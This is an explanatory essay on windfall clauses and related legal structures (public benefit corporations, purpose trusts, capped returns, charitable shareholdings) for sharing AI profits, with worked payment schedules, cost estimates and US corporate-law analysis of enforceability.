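# Windfall clauses, public benefit corporations and purpose trusts as ways to share the gains of AI

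## How company profits are divided, and the legal ways to redirect them

A company's profit goes by default to its shareholders, but several legal structures let a company commit part of it to other people. Over the past decade or so, researchers and some AI companies have turned to these structures as a way to share the gains of artificial intelligence. The main ones are the windfall clause, the public benefit corporation, the perpetual purpose trust, the capped return and the charitable shareholding. Each changes a different part of the ordinary arrangement between a company and its owners.

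### An ordinary company

Tarn, an invented company, sells translation software and takes in $100 million in a year. It spends $40 million on computing and other supplies and $30 million on staff. It also pays lenders $5 million in interest, which it owes whether or not it makes a profit. That leaves a profit of $25 million. The state takes a fifth of this in tax, leaving $20 million.

The shareholders have the claim on that $20 million, but they cannot withdraw it themselves. Tarn's board of directors decides how much to pay out, and when. Suppose the board pays $8 million in dividends, which are equal cash payments on every share. Tarn has 10 million shares, so each gets 80 cents. The board spends another $4 million on a buyback, in which Tarn buys its own shares from holders who want to sell. At $40 a share, this retires 100,000 shares, and each remaining share carries a claim about 1%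 larger. The last $8 million stays in the business to pay for new products. If those succeed, the shares rise in value and their owners can profit by selling them, without any payment from Tarn.

If the same year had instead brought a pre-tax profit of $25 billion, because the software turned out to do most office work, the lenders would still get their $5 million and the staff their salaries, perhaps with a raise. The state would take $5 billion. The other $20 billion would belong to the shareholders, even if nobody were greedy, because they own whatever is left after everyone else is paid. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe attributed this to companies' role in society, which is mainly to generate returns for investors.

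A share usually carries economic rights, which are a claim on money, and voting rights, which are a say in decisions, especially about who sits on the board. Suppose Tarn's founder owns 6 million shares, a pension fund 3 million and the staff 1 million. If the board pays out the whole $20 billion, the founder receives $12 billion. The founder also has 60% of the votes, which is enough to choose the board.

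A company's charter, also called its certificate of incorporation, sets its purpose, share classes and voting rules. It can separate the right to dividends from the right to vote by creating shares that carry only one of them. A charity with 3 million non-voting shares in Tarn would receive 30% of every dividend but have no say in whether Tarn pays one. A trust could control Tarn without receiving any dividends if it held a single special share that elects most of the directors.

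Fiduciary duty limits how directors can use a company's profits. It legally requires them to act with care and loyalty for the people or purpose they serve, which in an ordinary company means the company and its shareholders. The duty still leaves considerable room for gifts. In Delaware, the state where the most large American companies are incorporated, judges defer heavily to directors' business judgment and have accepted that a donation can serve a company by earning it goodwill. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a company's gift, although none of the companies in those cases was giving away billions.

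### Why AI profits might be very large and reach few people

Something like Tarn's $25 billion year becomes a public problem only if AI produces enormous profits and a handful of companies keep them. The simplest reason to expect this is that AI may replace workers instead of helping them, which would turn money companies used to spend on wages into profit. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, pointed out that wages have always been distributed more equally than income from capital. A shift from wages to capital income therefore widens inequality even while total income grows.

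O'Keefe and colleagues also pointed to the structure of the industry. Digital products cost little to supply to one more customer, which favours whichever company is already biggest. A general-purpose system can also apply what it learned in one field to others, so a single company might earn profits in law, logistics and medicine at once. But they noted that if skills prove hard to transfer between fields, many separate monopolies could form instead of one giant, and they described economists as far from consensus.

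National accounts show income moving towards owners. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) defines the labor share as the part of national income that goes to workers in wages and benefits, with the rest going to capital as profits, dividends, rents and interest. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that between 1980 and the third quarter of 2025, employees' share of American income fell from 58% to 51.4%, while the share going to corporate profits rose from 7.2% to 11.7%. AI can't account for much of this shift, because most of it happened before the current systems existed. The economist Gregory Daco, quoted in Fortune (2026), also says that the productivity gains behind the labor share's latest record low largely predate the AI boom.

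The companies building AI may not keep the money it brings in. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but its computing bill erased the profit, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported an operating loss for the quarter. A developer's promise to share its profits pays nothing in a quarter like that, however high its sales, and does not cover what its suppliers earn.

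Bostrom and colleagues argued, partly on grounds of risk, that people with no stake in a company should have a claim on its gains. They thought the arrival of superintelligence, AI that greatly outstrips human abilities, could endanger everyone alive. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share that danger, so in fairness she should share the benefit. Someone who doubts the danger can still accept the simpler argument that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

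Tax is the obvious way to redistribute company profits. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that elected governments often have more legitimacy in redistributing money than a private scheme does, but they argued that a tax mainly benefits the citizens of the country that levies it. A company can give across borders, and it can commit itself without waiting for legislation.

### Amount, control and enforcement

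Anyone designing or judging such a commitment needs to know how much the company will share, who controls the company, and who can enforce the promise. A structure can settle one of these questions without settling the others.

Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to give away a stated share of its profits if they become extremely large. If Tarn has promised 10% of any pre-tax profit above $1 billion, it owes $2.4 billion in the $25 billion year. The founder still has 60% of the votes, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that their clause distributes profits from AI without distributing control of it. If Tarn has signed a binding contract, the $2.4 billion is deducted before the shareholders receive anything, because the law allows a company to pay dividends only out of its surplus, which is what remains after its liabilities. If Tarn has only published a non-binding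 pledge, the board can pay the whole $20 billion to shareholders, and nobody has a legal claim to stop it.

A capped return limits what an investor may receive, and anything above the limit goes elsewhere. Suppose the pension fund paid $10 million for its shares and its return is capped at 100 times that amount, the multiple OpenAI set for its first round of investors. The fund's share of the $20 billion would be $6 billion. It would keep $1 billion, and the other $5 billion would go to the recipients named in the investment documents. A cap that high has no effect in an ordinary year, and it never changes who votes.

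A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose in its charter and the interests of the people the company affects. If Tarn became a PBC, its directors would have to weigh more interests, but the founder would still elect them. A PBC can also meet its duties without donating anything.

A perpetual purpose trust goes further in changing who controls a company. A purpose trust exists to achieve a stated purpose rather than to benefit named people, and a perpetual one has no end date, so it can hold a company's shares indefinitely. If Tarn's founder moved the 6 million shares into one, the trustees would elect Tarn's board. The trust would also have an enforcer, who could take the trustees to court if they departed from its purpose. What outsiders receive would depend on the dividends the board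 declares and the purpose the founder wrote down. If that purpose were to keep Tarn independent, the trust might never pay them anything.

In a charitable shareholding, a charity or foundation owns part of the company. When Google filed to go public in 2004, it announced that it would put roughly 1% of its equity and profits into a foundation, and it did so the next year. The size of the holding determines the charity's portion of each dividend, and the charity's influence depends on whether its shares carry voting rights. Enforcement is less of a concern than with a pledge because the charity already owns the shares, but a small shareholder cannot make a board declare a dividend. Each structure has gaps, so companies tend to combine them, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

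### Where the windfall clause came from

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom proposed a norm that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and offered the clause as a way for a company to follow it. Shareholders would receive profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and everything above that would go to all of humanity evenly. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing, because hardly any company would ever reach the ceiling and managers do not plan around such remote possibilities.

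Bostrom and colleagues made a more general case for deciding early in a chapter they first drafted in 2016. They borrowed John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what place they will have under them. With AI, this ignorance is partly real, because nobody is sure who will build the most powerful systems, or where. A second billion dollars is worth less to its owner than the first, so parties who do not yet know which of them will win should all be willing to insure one another. The winner no longer has this reason to join once the outcome is known.

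O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that people at the Oxford institute liked the idea but had done nothing with it, because they were unsure whether directors could sign such a promise without breaching their fiduciary duty. As an intern there in the summer of 2018, O'Keefe took on the legal research and concluded that it was not a particularly hard case. The institute's Centre for the Governance of AI opened that same year, according to *AI*, a University of Oxford statement on the impact of its research. The Centre published the full report in 2020. OpenAI was among the funders, and O'Keefe had by then taken a job there.

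The report changed Bostrom's proposal in two ways. It made the clause a contract instead of a moral norm, and it replaced the single ceiling with a windfall function, a schedule that says what share of profits a company owes at each level of profit. It also put a number on the cost of promising early. The authors imagined a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and which would then owe about $488 billion a year for ever. Discounted at 10% a year, because money due decades from now is worth less today, that obligation comes to about $65 billion. Multiplied by the 1% chance, it comes to $649 million. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million on the same price basis. (The authors discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year. Dividing by 1.1, the more usual method, gives about $1.08 billion.)

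So the promise is affordable under those guesses, but its cost depends heavily on them. With a 10% chance and a 15-year wait, the same formula gives a cost today of about $100 billion, which no board would approve as ordinary philanthropy.

O'Keefe and colleagues also considered the objection that if the clause costs companies so little, it can't be worth much to the public. They answered that shareholders discount the distant future steeply and the public should not, because a lasting concentration of wealth and power does just as much harm if it arrives late. Their point about discounting seems right, but the 1% chance reduces the public's expected gain by the same proportion as the company's expected cost. They also argued that a clause could do some good without ever paying out, by calming fears about AI and strengthening the norm of sharing its benefits, though this is much harder to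 measure.

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in the shorter conference version of *The Windfall Clause*, wanted the clause in force before any single AI company had a serious prospect of windfall profits. The full report warned that companies would become less willing to sign as that prospect grew clearer. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom's book had already noted that the best time to agree is while nobody knows who will gain most. At that stage, however, few people think the matter is important enough to act on.

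## Setting the trigger and the share

A company that signs a windfall clause early has to decide, before it knows what it will earn, how much profit counts as a windfall and how much of it to give away. O'Keefe and colleagues combined the two decisions in a windfall function, which they meant as an illustration for others to improve on. They accepted that the ideal version might look very different.

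### The 2020 schedule

The function works like an income tax, with brackets set as percentages of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A company owes nothing on yearly profit (before income tax) up to 0.1% of gross world product, and a rising share of each slice above that. The dollar figures below assume a gross world product of $128 trillion, the International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026, as reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

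| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | The same slice in dollars | Share owed on that slice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $128 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.8 trillion | 50% |

If P is the company's profit and G is gross world product, the amount owed, W, is:

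W = 0.01 × max(0, P − 0.001G) + 0.19 × max(0, P − 0.01G) + 0.30 × max(0, P − 0.1G)

Here max(0, x) means x if x is positive, and zero otherwise. Each term raises the rate at one threshold. The first raises it from zero to 1%, the second by 19 points to 20%, and the third by 30 points to 50%.

The 1% rate is roughly what a typical large American company already gives to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to start paying long before a windfall arrived, so that they got used to it and the people distributing the money could set up their procedures while little was at stake. The 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate, so the clause adds a second layer of tax for a company that reaches it. They found it hard to imagine a company in the top bracket, since one with a 20% profit margin would need sales equal to half of gross world product.

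### Two companies under the schedule

Suppose a company makes a profit of $6 trillion in a year, equal to 4.7% of gross world product. It owes nothing on the first $128 billion. On the next $1.152 trillion it owes 1%, which is $11.5 billion, and on the remaining $4.72 trillion it owes 20%, which is $944 billion. The total is about $956 billion, or 16% of its profit.

The chipmaker Nvidia can serve as a hypothetical signatory. It reported a profit before tax of $50.4 billion for the quarter to January 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026) and $141.4 billion for the next two quarters together (NVIDIA, 2026). For the quarter to October, it announced a net income of $65.3 billion, or about $79 billion before tax if it paid tax at 17%, the middle of the range it had forecast. The four quarters add up to roughly $270 billion, or 0.21% of gross world product. Nvidia would owe 1% of the $142 billion above the first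 threshold, or $1.4 billion. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter alone (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026).

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues knew of only one company above the first threshold, the state-owned oil producer Saudi Aramco. Apple's profits in 2018 were 0.06% of gross world product. Some people doubted that the clause would ever pay out, and Nvidia's results are partial evidence against that. But the clause would pay large sums only from 1% of gross world product, a level no company in the report's historical search had ever reached. Nvidia would need almost five times its present profit to reach it. Its pre-tax profit more than doubled over the past year, and if it kept doubling every year it would reach that level in under three years, though I don't expect any company this large to grow that fast for long.

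A designer who wanted payments to start sooner could cut every threshold to a tenth of its level. Nvidia would then owe about $30 billion, or 11% of its profit, but boards would be much more reluctant to sign such a clause.

### Profit, revenue or company value

The argument for using profit as the trigger is that a company owes nothing in a year when it makes no profit. But companies have a good deal of control over the profit they report. Suppose a company is on course for a $2 trillion profit, on which it would owe $155 billion. If it instead spends $1.9 trillion on research and rented computing to train its next models, its reported profit falls to $100 billion and it owes nothing. Its shareholders may be no worse off, because the company should earn more later. The recipients have to wait for those later profits, which the company can also reinvest.

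O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw that a badly designed clause could lead companies to spend unnecessarily to keep profits low. The 20% rate limits this. Ignoring tax, a company that wastes a dollar saves 20 cents and its owners lose the other 80, so it never gains from pure waste. But it does gain from spending that returns 85 cents on the dollar, which a court would struggle to distinguish from a sensible investment that turned out badly. At a 50% rate, the company gains from any spending that returns more than 50 cents on the dollar.

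Reported profit also differs from cash. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia made $71.5 billion before tax, but its operations brought in $24.1 billion of cash, largely because the amount customers owed it grew by $22.3 billion. A 20% charge on that profit would have taken $14 billion of the $24 billion. Its profit for the half-year also included $23.7 billion of gains on shares it held in other companies. Under the schedule, it would owe 1% of those gains, with no refund if the shares later fell.

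Measuring each year separately causes further trouble. A company that earns 0.5% of gross world product one year and 1.5% the next owes about $145 billion over the two years. If it had earned 1% in both years, it would owe $23 billion. So the schedule penalises companies with uneven profits and rewards any company that can move income from a good year to a bad one. A clause that averaged profits over several years would remove most of this difference. (Moving profits to another company is a separate problem, which the contract has to deal with.)

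Revenue is harder to shrink because reinvestment does not reduce it, but it is a poor guide to what a company can afford. A charge of 10% of revenue would have cost Nvidia $11.6 billion in the October quarter, or 15% of its operating profit. The same charge would have cost Anthropic $1.7 billion in a quarter when it made an operating loss. A rate low enough for Anthropic would collect little from Nvidia, although windfall clauses are meant for companies with Nvidia's margins.

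O'Keefe and colleagues considered a function based on market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares, "especially promising". Investors price shares on the profits they expect, so a company that reinvests everything can still be worth trillions. Directors also can't easily push the value down without upsetting shareholders. But the company may have to pay in a year without profits. A company whose shares do not trade publicly also has no daily price, only the valuation that a few investors agree on when it raises money. Even so, Anthropic's fund uses steps in the company's valuation.

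Market values also swing more than profits do. Nvidia's shares closed at $155.46 on the day in November when it announced its fiscal third-quarter results, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达第三财季净利润增长105%至652.87亿美元，数据中心收入增110%* (2026), a Chinese news report. That was 36% below their 52-week high, even though quarterly profit had doubled in a year. Nvidia had about 24.2 billion shares, so its value had fallen from roughly $5.9 trillion to $3.8 trillion. It would have met a $5 trillion trigger at the high but not in November. A trigger based on average market value over a year or more would be safer.

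The price of a single share is a worse trigger than the value of the whole company. Tarn, the invented software company, has 10 million shares at $40, so it is worth $400 million. If it sells another 10 million shares at $40, its value doubles to $800 million but its share price stays at $40. An AI developer that raises money repeatedly could become enormous this way while its share price rises much more slowly. Share splits and buybacks also distort the price, so a contract that used it would have to adjust for them as well as for new shares.

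### Rates and thresholds

The schedule's rates are marginal, so each applies only to the profit inside its bracket. This prevents a sudden jump in the amount a company owes. If a company instead owed 20% of its entire profit once that profit passed 1% of gross world product, it would owe $11.5 billion at a profit of $1.28 trillion, and one more dollar of profit would raise the bill to $256 billion. Its owners would be worse off at any profit between $1.28 trillion and about $1.59 trillion than if the company had stopped at the threshold. A smoothly rising rate would also soften the jump in the marginal rate from 1% to 20%, but O'Keefe and colleagues thought people might find it harder to follow.

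A single rate on all profit is simpler still, with no thresholds to argue about, and it would bring in money now. Google's 1% pledge worked roughly like this. But a rate high enough to matter in a windfall would take money that a young company needs to compete.

The threshold can be fixed or grow over time. Bostrom's example of a trillion dollars a year was fixed, and inflation would lower such a threshold in real terms every year. A threshold tied to gross world product rises with both prices and output. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) forecast a gross world product of $158.4 trillion for 2031, which would raise the first threshold to $158 billion.

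If AI made the world economy ten times larger, however, a company could earn $10 trillion a year and still be in the 1% bracket. It would owe $87 billion, less than 1% of its profit. With the economy at its present size, it would owe about $1.76 trillion on the same profit. A relative threshold is right if the worry is that one company will receive too much of the world's income, but it is a flaw if the money is supposed to support people who have lost their jobs, since their needs do not shrink when the economy grows.

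A relative threshold also requires the parties to agree on the size of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed using the estimates of a named body such as the World Bank, and thought the remaining ambiguity was manageable. The contract would still have to specify how to convert national figures into dollars. The IMF's April figure for 2026 was $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, but $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Using the second figure, Nvidia's bill would fall by two thirds, to about $480 million.

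Revisions to the forecast matter less. The IMF (2025) had expected $123.6 trillion for 2026. The increase to $128 trillion a year later would save the company with $6 trillion in profits about $8 billion, under 1% of what it owes. Even so, the contract should specify which edition counts.

A bigger weakness, in my reading of the arithmetic, is that the thresholds apply to each company separately.

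Ten companies that each made profits equal to 0.9% of gross world product would together make $11.5 trillion and owe $102 billion, or 0.9% of their profits. A single company with the same total profit would owe about $2.06 trillion, or 18%. If AI produces many separate monopolies instead of one giant, the schedule will collect little. Lower thresholds would raise more, as would a rule that applied the thresholds to the signatories' combined profits, although rivals might not want their bills to depend on one another's success.

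These payments come on top of ordinary company tax. If they were not deductible, an American company taxed at 21% would lose 41 cents of each extra dollar in the 20% bracket and 71 cents in the top one. The 2020 report describes a rule that let American companies deduct gifts only up to 10% of taxable income, and the company with $6 trillion in profits would be giving 16%. O'Keefe and colleagues left tax out of the schedule because of its complexity. They tentatively recommended that a well-designed and widely accepted global tax replace the clause, and that an independent body judge whether a tax qualified. In the conference version, they suggested relief for companies whose combined burden exceeded a reasonable limit.

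### Cash or shares

A company can also promise shares. O'Keefe and colleagues described one variant in which the company issues new shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value pass a set level. If Tarn promised a tenth of the company, it would issue about 1.11 million new shares on top of its existing 10 million, and the founder's holding would fall from 60% to 54%. Another variant uses contingent convertible bonds, which the nonprofit could turn into shares only if the company made windfall profits. OpenAI's foundation holds a warrant, a related device.

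The main argument for promising the charity shares instead of cash is that it could make raising money easier. Investors may avoid a company that owes a large part of its future profits to charity and invest in a rival that has made no such promise. If it owes the charity shares, the company can reassure new investors by offering them preferred stock, which has a claim on the windfall ahead of the charity's. This arrangement may require changing the company's charter. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the charity's shares to carry no votes.

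Shares do not guarantee their recipients any income. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia paid $6.0 billion in dividends and spent $19.7 billion on buybacks, on a net profit of $59.7 billion. A charity with 1% of the shares would have received $60 million in dividends, against $597 million if it had been owed 1% of the profit. A year earlier, before the board raised the dividend, it would have received $2.4 million in dividends. The charity could sell some shares to raise cash, but it would give up part of its claim on later profits. Shares suit recipients who can wait and believe the company will keep growing, but cash is better for people who need help in the year they lose their jobs.

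### What the promise costs on the day of signing

The estimate of $649 million for an early signatory comes from a short formula:

expected cost = chance × yearly payment × 0.9^(years until the first payment) ÷ 0.1

Dividing by 0.1 adds up payments that continue forever. To argue that directors may rely on such an estimate, O'Keefe and colleagues compared the clause with stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually brought a gain of more than $5.3 billion before tax. In hindsight this pay was excessive, but the options were worth far less when the board granted them. On this argument, a fair judge would also assess directors who sign a windfall clause by what they could expect at the time.

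The comparison is sound about timing but weaker about benefits, because a payment to charity, unlike an option, gives nobody an incentive to do work that might raise the share price. The company has to benefit in other ways, such as goodwill, easier recruitment and less hostility from governments.

To test the estimate, the table below keeps the report's yearly payment of $488 billion, in 2010 dollars, and changes the other inputs.

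| Chance of a windfall | Years until the first payment | Yearly discount | Expected cost at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | 10% | $0.65 billion |
| 1% | 41 | 5% | $11.9 billion |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | $17 billion |
| 10% | 10 | 10% | $170 billion |

The first figure is small as much because of the long wait as because of the low probability. In 2019, a wait of 41 years may have seemed reasonable for a company with no special lead. For a leading AI developer in 2026, ten years is at least as plausible, and with that shorter wait the cost is $17 billion even at a 1% chance.

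A company can also underestimate the cost by applying the schedule to its average forecast profit. A company certain to earn 1% of gross world product would owe $11.5 billion a year. If it instead had a one-in-ten chance of earning 10% and would otherwise earn nothing, its average profit would be the same, but its average payment would be $232 billion a year, about twenty times as much. The rates rise with profit, so most of the cost comes from the extreme outcomes, which are also the hardest to forecast.

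O'Keefe and colleagues expected the clause to have little effect on a company's incentives, because windfall profits make up very little of its present value. That is plausible for a company that investors value for steady sales of existing products, but doubtful for an AI developer that loses money today and whose investors are paying for a chance at enormous profits. In the report's example, the clause takes almost 10% of the windfall, however unlikely the windfall is.

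One remedy in the 2020 report for the high cost of signing late is to ask less of companies that are more likely to succeed. A company with a 10% chance of a windfall could sign at a tenth of the normal rates and face the same expected cost as a company with a 1% chance at full rates. But if the first company earned the windfall, it would pay 2% on the slice of profits where the second would have paid 20%, so the public would receive the least from the companies most likely to earn a windfall.

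## Making the promise legally binding

Whatever share of its profits a company offers, the recipients will get the money only if somebody can make the company pay. If Tarn's chief executive has only announced at a conference that the company will give away 10% of any pre-tax profit above $1 billion, nobody can collect, because the promise wasn't made to any particular charity.

Tarn could bind itself by signing a contract with a charity (call it Harbour), by writing the promise into its charter, or by giving Harbour shares straight away.

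| | Contract | Charter provision | Gift of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What creates it | An agreement with Harbour, an exchange and definite terms | A board proposal and a shareholder vote | The transfer itself |
| Who can sue | Harbour | Tarn's shareholders | Harbour, as a shareholder |
| Who can release Tarn | Harbour | The board and a majority of the votes | Nobody, because Tarn owes nothing more |
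| Usual remedy | An order to pay the money due | An order to stop or undo the breach | An order protecting Harbour's rights as an owner |

### Contract, charter provision or gift

A contract needs a second party, and each side normally has to give something. O'Keefe and colleagues called the second party the distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. In exchange for Tarn's promise, Harbour could agree to set up grant programmes and to publicise Tarn's part in them.

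Even if Harbour gives nothing in return, a promise to donate to it is easier to enforce than most promises of a gift. Under the Restatement of Contracts, a summary of the law that American judges often follow, a promise to donate to charity can bind the donor without proof that anyone relied on it. In one of its illustrations, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five yearly instalments and dies after paying two, and the estate owes the rest. Courts in California and New York still require evidence that somebody acted on the promise, which Harbour could show by hiring staff or persuading other companies to sign. Giving something in return is still safer, because a court that enforces a promise made for nothing may limit what the charity recovers.

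The terms also have to be definite enough for a judge to work out what Tarn owes. "A fair share of our AI profits" would probably be too vague. Tarn and Harbour need to agree on the formula, the accounting rules, who audits the figures and when payment is due. Starting with small payments helps legally, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, because once Tarn has paid a few times, it will struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound.

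A charter provision is easier to undo. With 60% of the votes, Tarn's founder can adopt the provision and repeal it once a windfall looks likely. If Tarn ignored the provision, the other shareholders could sue, but winning would reduce their own dividends. Harbour would have good reason to sue, but could do so only if it owned shares.

One solution is to issue Harbour a separate class of shares whose terms include the windfall payment. In Delaware, a class gets its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights, so the founder's 60% would no longer be enough. The drafter should extend that vote to changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise", because Delaware courts have let companies use a merger to remove rights that the charter protected only against amendment.

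Once Tarn has given Harbour the shares, Harbour has no promise left to enforce. Harbour's own trustees could still sell the shares cheaply to the founder, in which case the state attorney general, who supervises charities, would usually be responsible for suing them. Tarn, however, would bear the whole cost at once. A million new shares at $40 would be worth $40 million, twice Tarn's profit after tax in an ordinary year. If Tarn only promises to issue the shares later, Harbour must again rely on a contract.

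### Whether directors may sign

Directors can sign a windfall clause only if the company has the power to give money away and they use that power in line with their fiduciary duty. Judges once treated charitable gifts as beyond a board's power, as the online law textbook Open Casebook explains, but the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* now allows every company to make donations "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes" and sets no maximum.

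Fiduciary duty is a harder problem. In *A.P. Smith v. Barlow* (1953), New Jersey's highest court upheld a manufacturer's gift of $1,500 to Princeton University. In *Theodora v. Henderson* (1969), the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, upheld a gift of $528,000 to a foundation. The court required gifts to be reasonable and used the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, then 5% of taxable income, as a "helpful guide". In *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court approved the settlement of a lawsuit over an oil company's plan to build a museum for its chief executive's art collection. It did so without resolving the parties' dispute over whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%.

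The business judgment rule underlies these cases. A court will not substitute its own view for the directors' if they inform themselves, have no personal interest in the decision and rationally believe it is good for the company. The waste doctrine sets the outer limit of this protection. A payment is waste if it is so one-sided that no sensible businessperson could think the company got fair value for it.

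The precedents are weaker than they look. *Barlow* was a friendly suit, in which the two sides were not real opponents, and the judges in *Kahn* were reviewing a settlement, so they did not rule on the gift after a trial. None of the three cases involved a gift even a thousandth the size of a full windfall payment. As a share of profit, the $956 billion due from the company with $6 trillion in profits is within the range the parties argued over in *Kahn*, but the oil company in that case was funding one museum, while a windfall clause could require payments year after year.

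O'Keefe and colleagues cited a 2007 Chancery case that gives some support to the argument that a court should look at the expected cost on the day of signing. Tyson Foods had agreed to pay benefits to a consultant's wife after the consultant's death. The court said that even on a claim of waste, the relevant figure would be the cost of the risk when the company took it on, not the amount it eventually paid.

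That helps a company with a remote chance of a windfall much more than a leading AI developer, whose expected cost could easily be $17 billion. For a gift of that size to fall within the present deduction limit of 10% of taxable income, a company would need $170 billion of taxable income in the year it signed, and a developer that is losing money has none. The 10% figure is only a guide. Directors can also point to what the company gains from signing, but they would need some evidence that those gains are worth billions. It would be safer to get the shareholders' approval, or to sign before outside investors arrive, so that they can account for the clause in what they pay for their shares. The directors of a public benefit corporation also have more room to give.

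The deduction limit also affects the cost of the promise. Since the start of 2026, American companies have also been able to deduct only the part of their gifts that exceeds 1% of taxable income. Under both rules, the company with $6 trillion in profits could deduct at most $540 billion of its $956 billion, and it would pay about $87 billion in tax on the rest at the 21% rate. Nvidia's hypothetical $1.4 billion would be about half a percent of its profit, so on its own it would not be deductible.

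Directors also need to be careful about who chooses the recipients. The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* topic page lists a 2023 post by the commentator Larks, titled "A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics". In legal terms, the criticism is that a chief executive who can direct the money gains personal influence from a payment that costs the shareholders billions. Requiring the board to approve each donation would not help much, since after *Kahn* a Delaware court is unlikely to object to an executive's favourite charity. A director employed by the charity is in a worse position, because courts have held that such directors are not independent of the charity's donors. It would be better to take the choice away from the company and give it to a distributor that the chief executive does not control.

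### If a shareholder sues to stop the payments

The most likely challenge is a shareholder asking a court to block the payments. A Delaware judge would ask whether the directors breached their duty, whether the shareholder faces harm that money cannot repair, and whether blocking the payments would be fair to everyone involved. Money can easily make up for lost profits, but a threatened breach of fiduciary duty seems to count as irreparable harm on its own. So if the directors breached their duty by signing, the outcome would depend on whether blocking the payments is fair.

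O'Keefe and colleagues thought Harbour would win on fairness as an innocent third party with a contract. In a 2012 case, shareholders of the pipeline company El Paso showed that their challenge to its sale to Kinder Morgan would probably succeed, but the judge refused to rewrite the deal because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the terms they wanted. In the *Revlon* takeover fight of the 1980s, however, the court suspended contractual rights that a friendly bidder had obtained as part of a plan to shut out a rival. Harbour therefore needs its own lawyers and a record of real bargaining. Even then, its case is weaker than Kinder Morgan's, since a judge may feel less sympathy for a charity that gave only publicity in exchange for billions.

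The time limit on lawsuits favours Harbour. Delaware judges normally apply a three-year limit to claims of this kind, starting when the parties sign. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986. They argued that each payment was a new wrong, but the court held that the only possible wrong was signing the contract. A windfall clause would therefore be most vulnerable in its first three years, long before it requires large payments.

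### Tying the hands of later boards

The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed this approach to time limits in January 2026, in litigation over the investment bank Moelis. In 2014 the bank had signed an agreement that gave its founder and controlling shareholder power over decisions that Delaware law leaves to the board. Nine years later a small shareholder sued. The Court of Chancery held in 2024 that parts of the agreement were void, so the delay did not bar the suit. The Supreme Court reversed, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026). The company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, so they were at most voidable, and the shareholder had sued too late. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the terms were valid, and it left room for later challenges to how a company uses such an agreement in particular circumstances.

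By then the Delaware legislature had already changed the company statute. Since August 2024, section 122(18) has let a corporation promise a shareholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with somebody's consent. The section also covers older agreements, except those in lawsuits that were already pending or finished. Delaware amended the statute again in 2026, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes only to three other sections.

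Most of a windfall clause does not need this help. A promise to pay money is a debt, and boards bind their successors to debts whenever they issue a thirty-year bond. The terms that protect the debt are more difficult. If Harbour can veto a merger or the sale of Tarn's best software, it holds the kind of power that was in dispute at Moelis. Section 122(18) would allow that veto, but only in a contract with a current or prospective shareholder "in its or their capacity as such". So Tarn should sell Harbour shares, probably more than one, because a court might doubt that a charity with a single $40 share was bargaining as a shareholder.

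The charter is still the safer place for restrictions on the board. According to LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026), the Court of Chancery in June 2026 read the *Moelis* ruling as implicitly rejecting the idea that there is a core of board power that even the charter cannot limit. The judge also expected the effect of *Moelis* on disputes over board power to be hard to predict.

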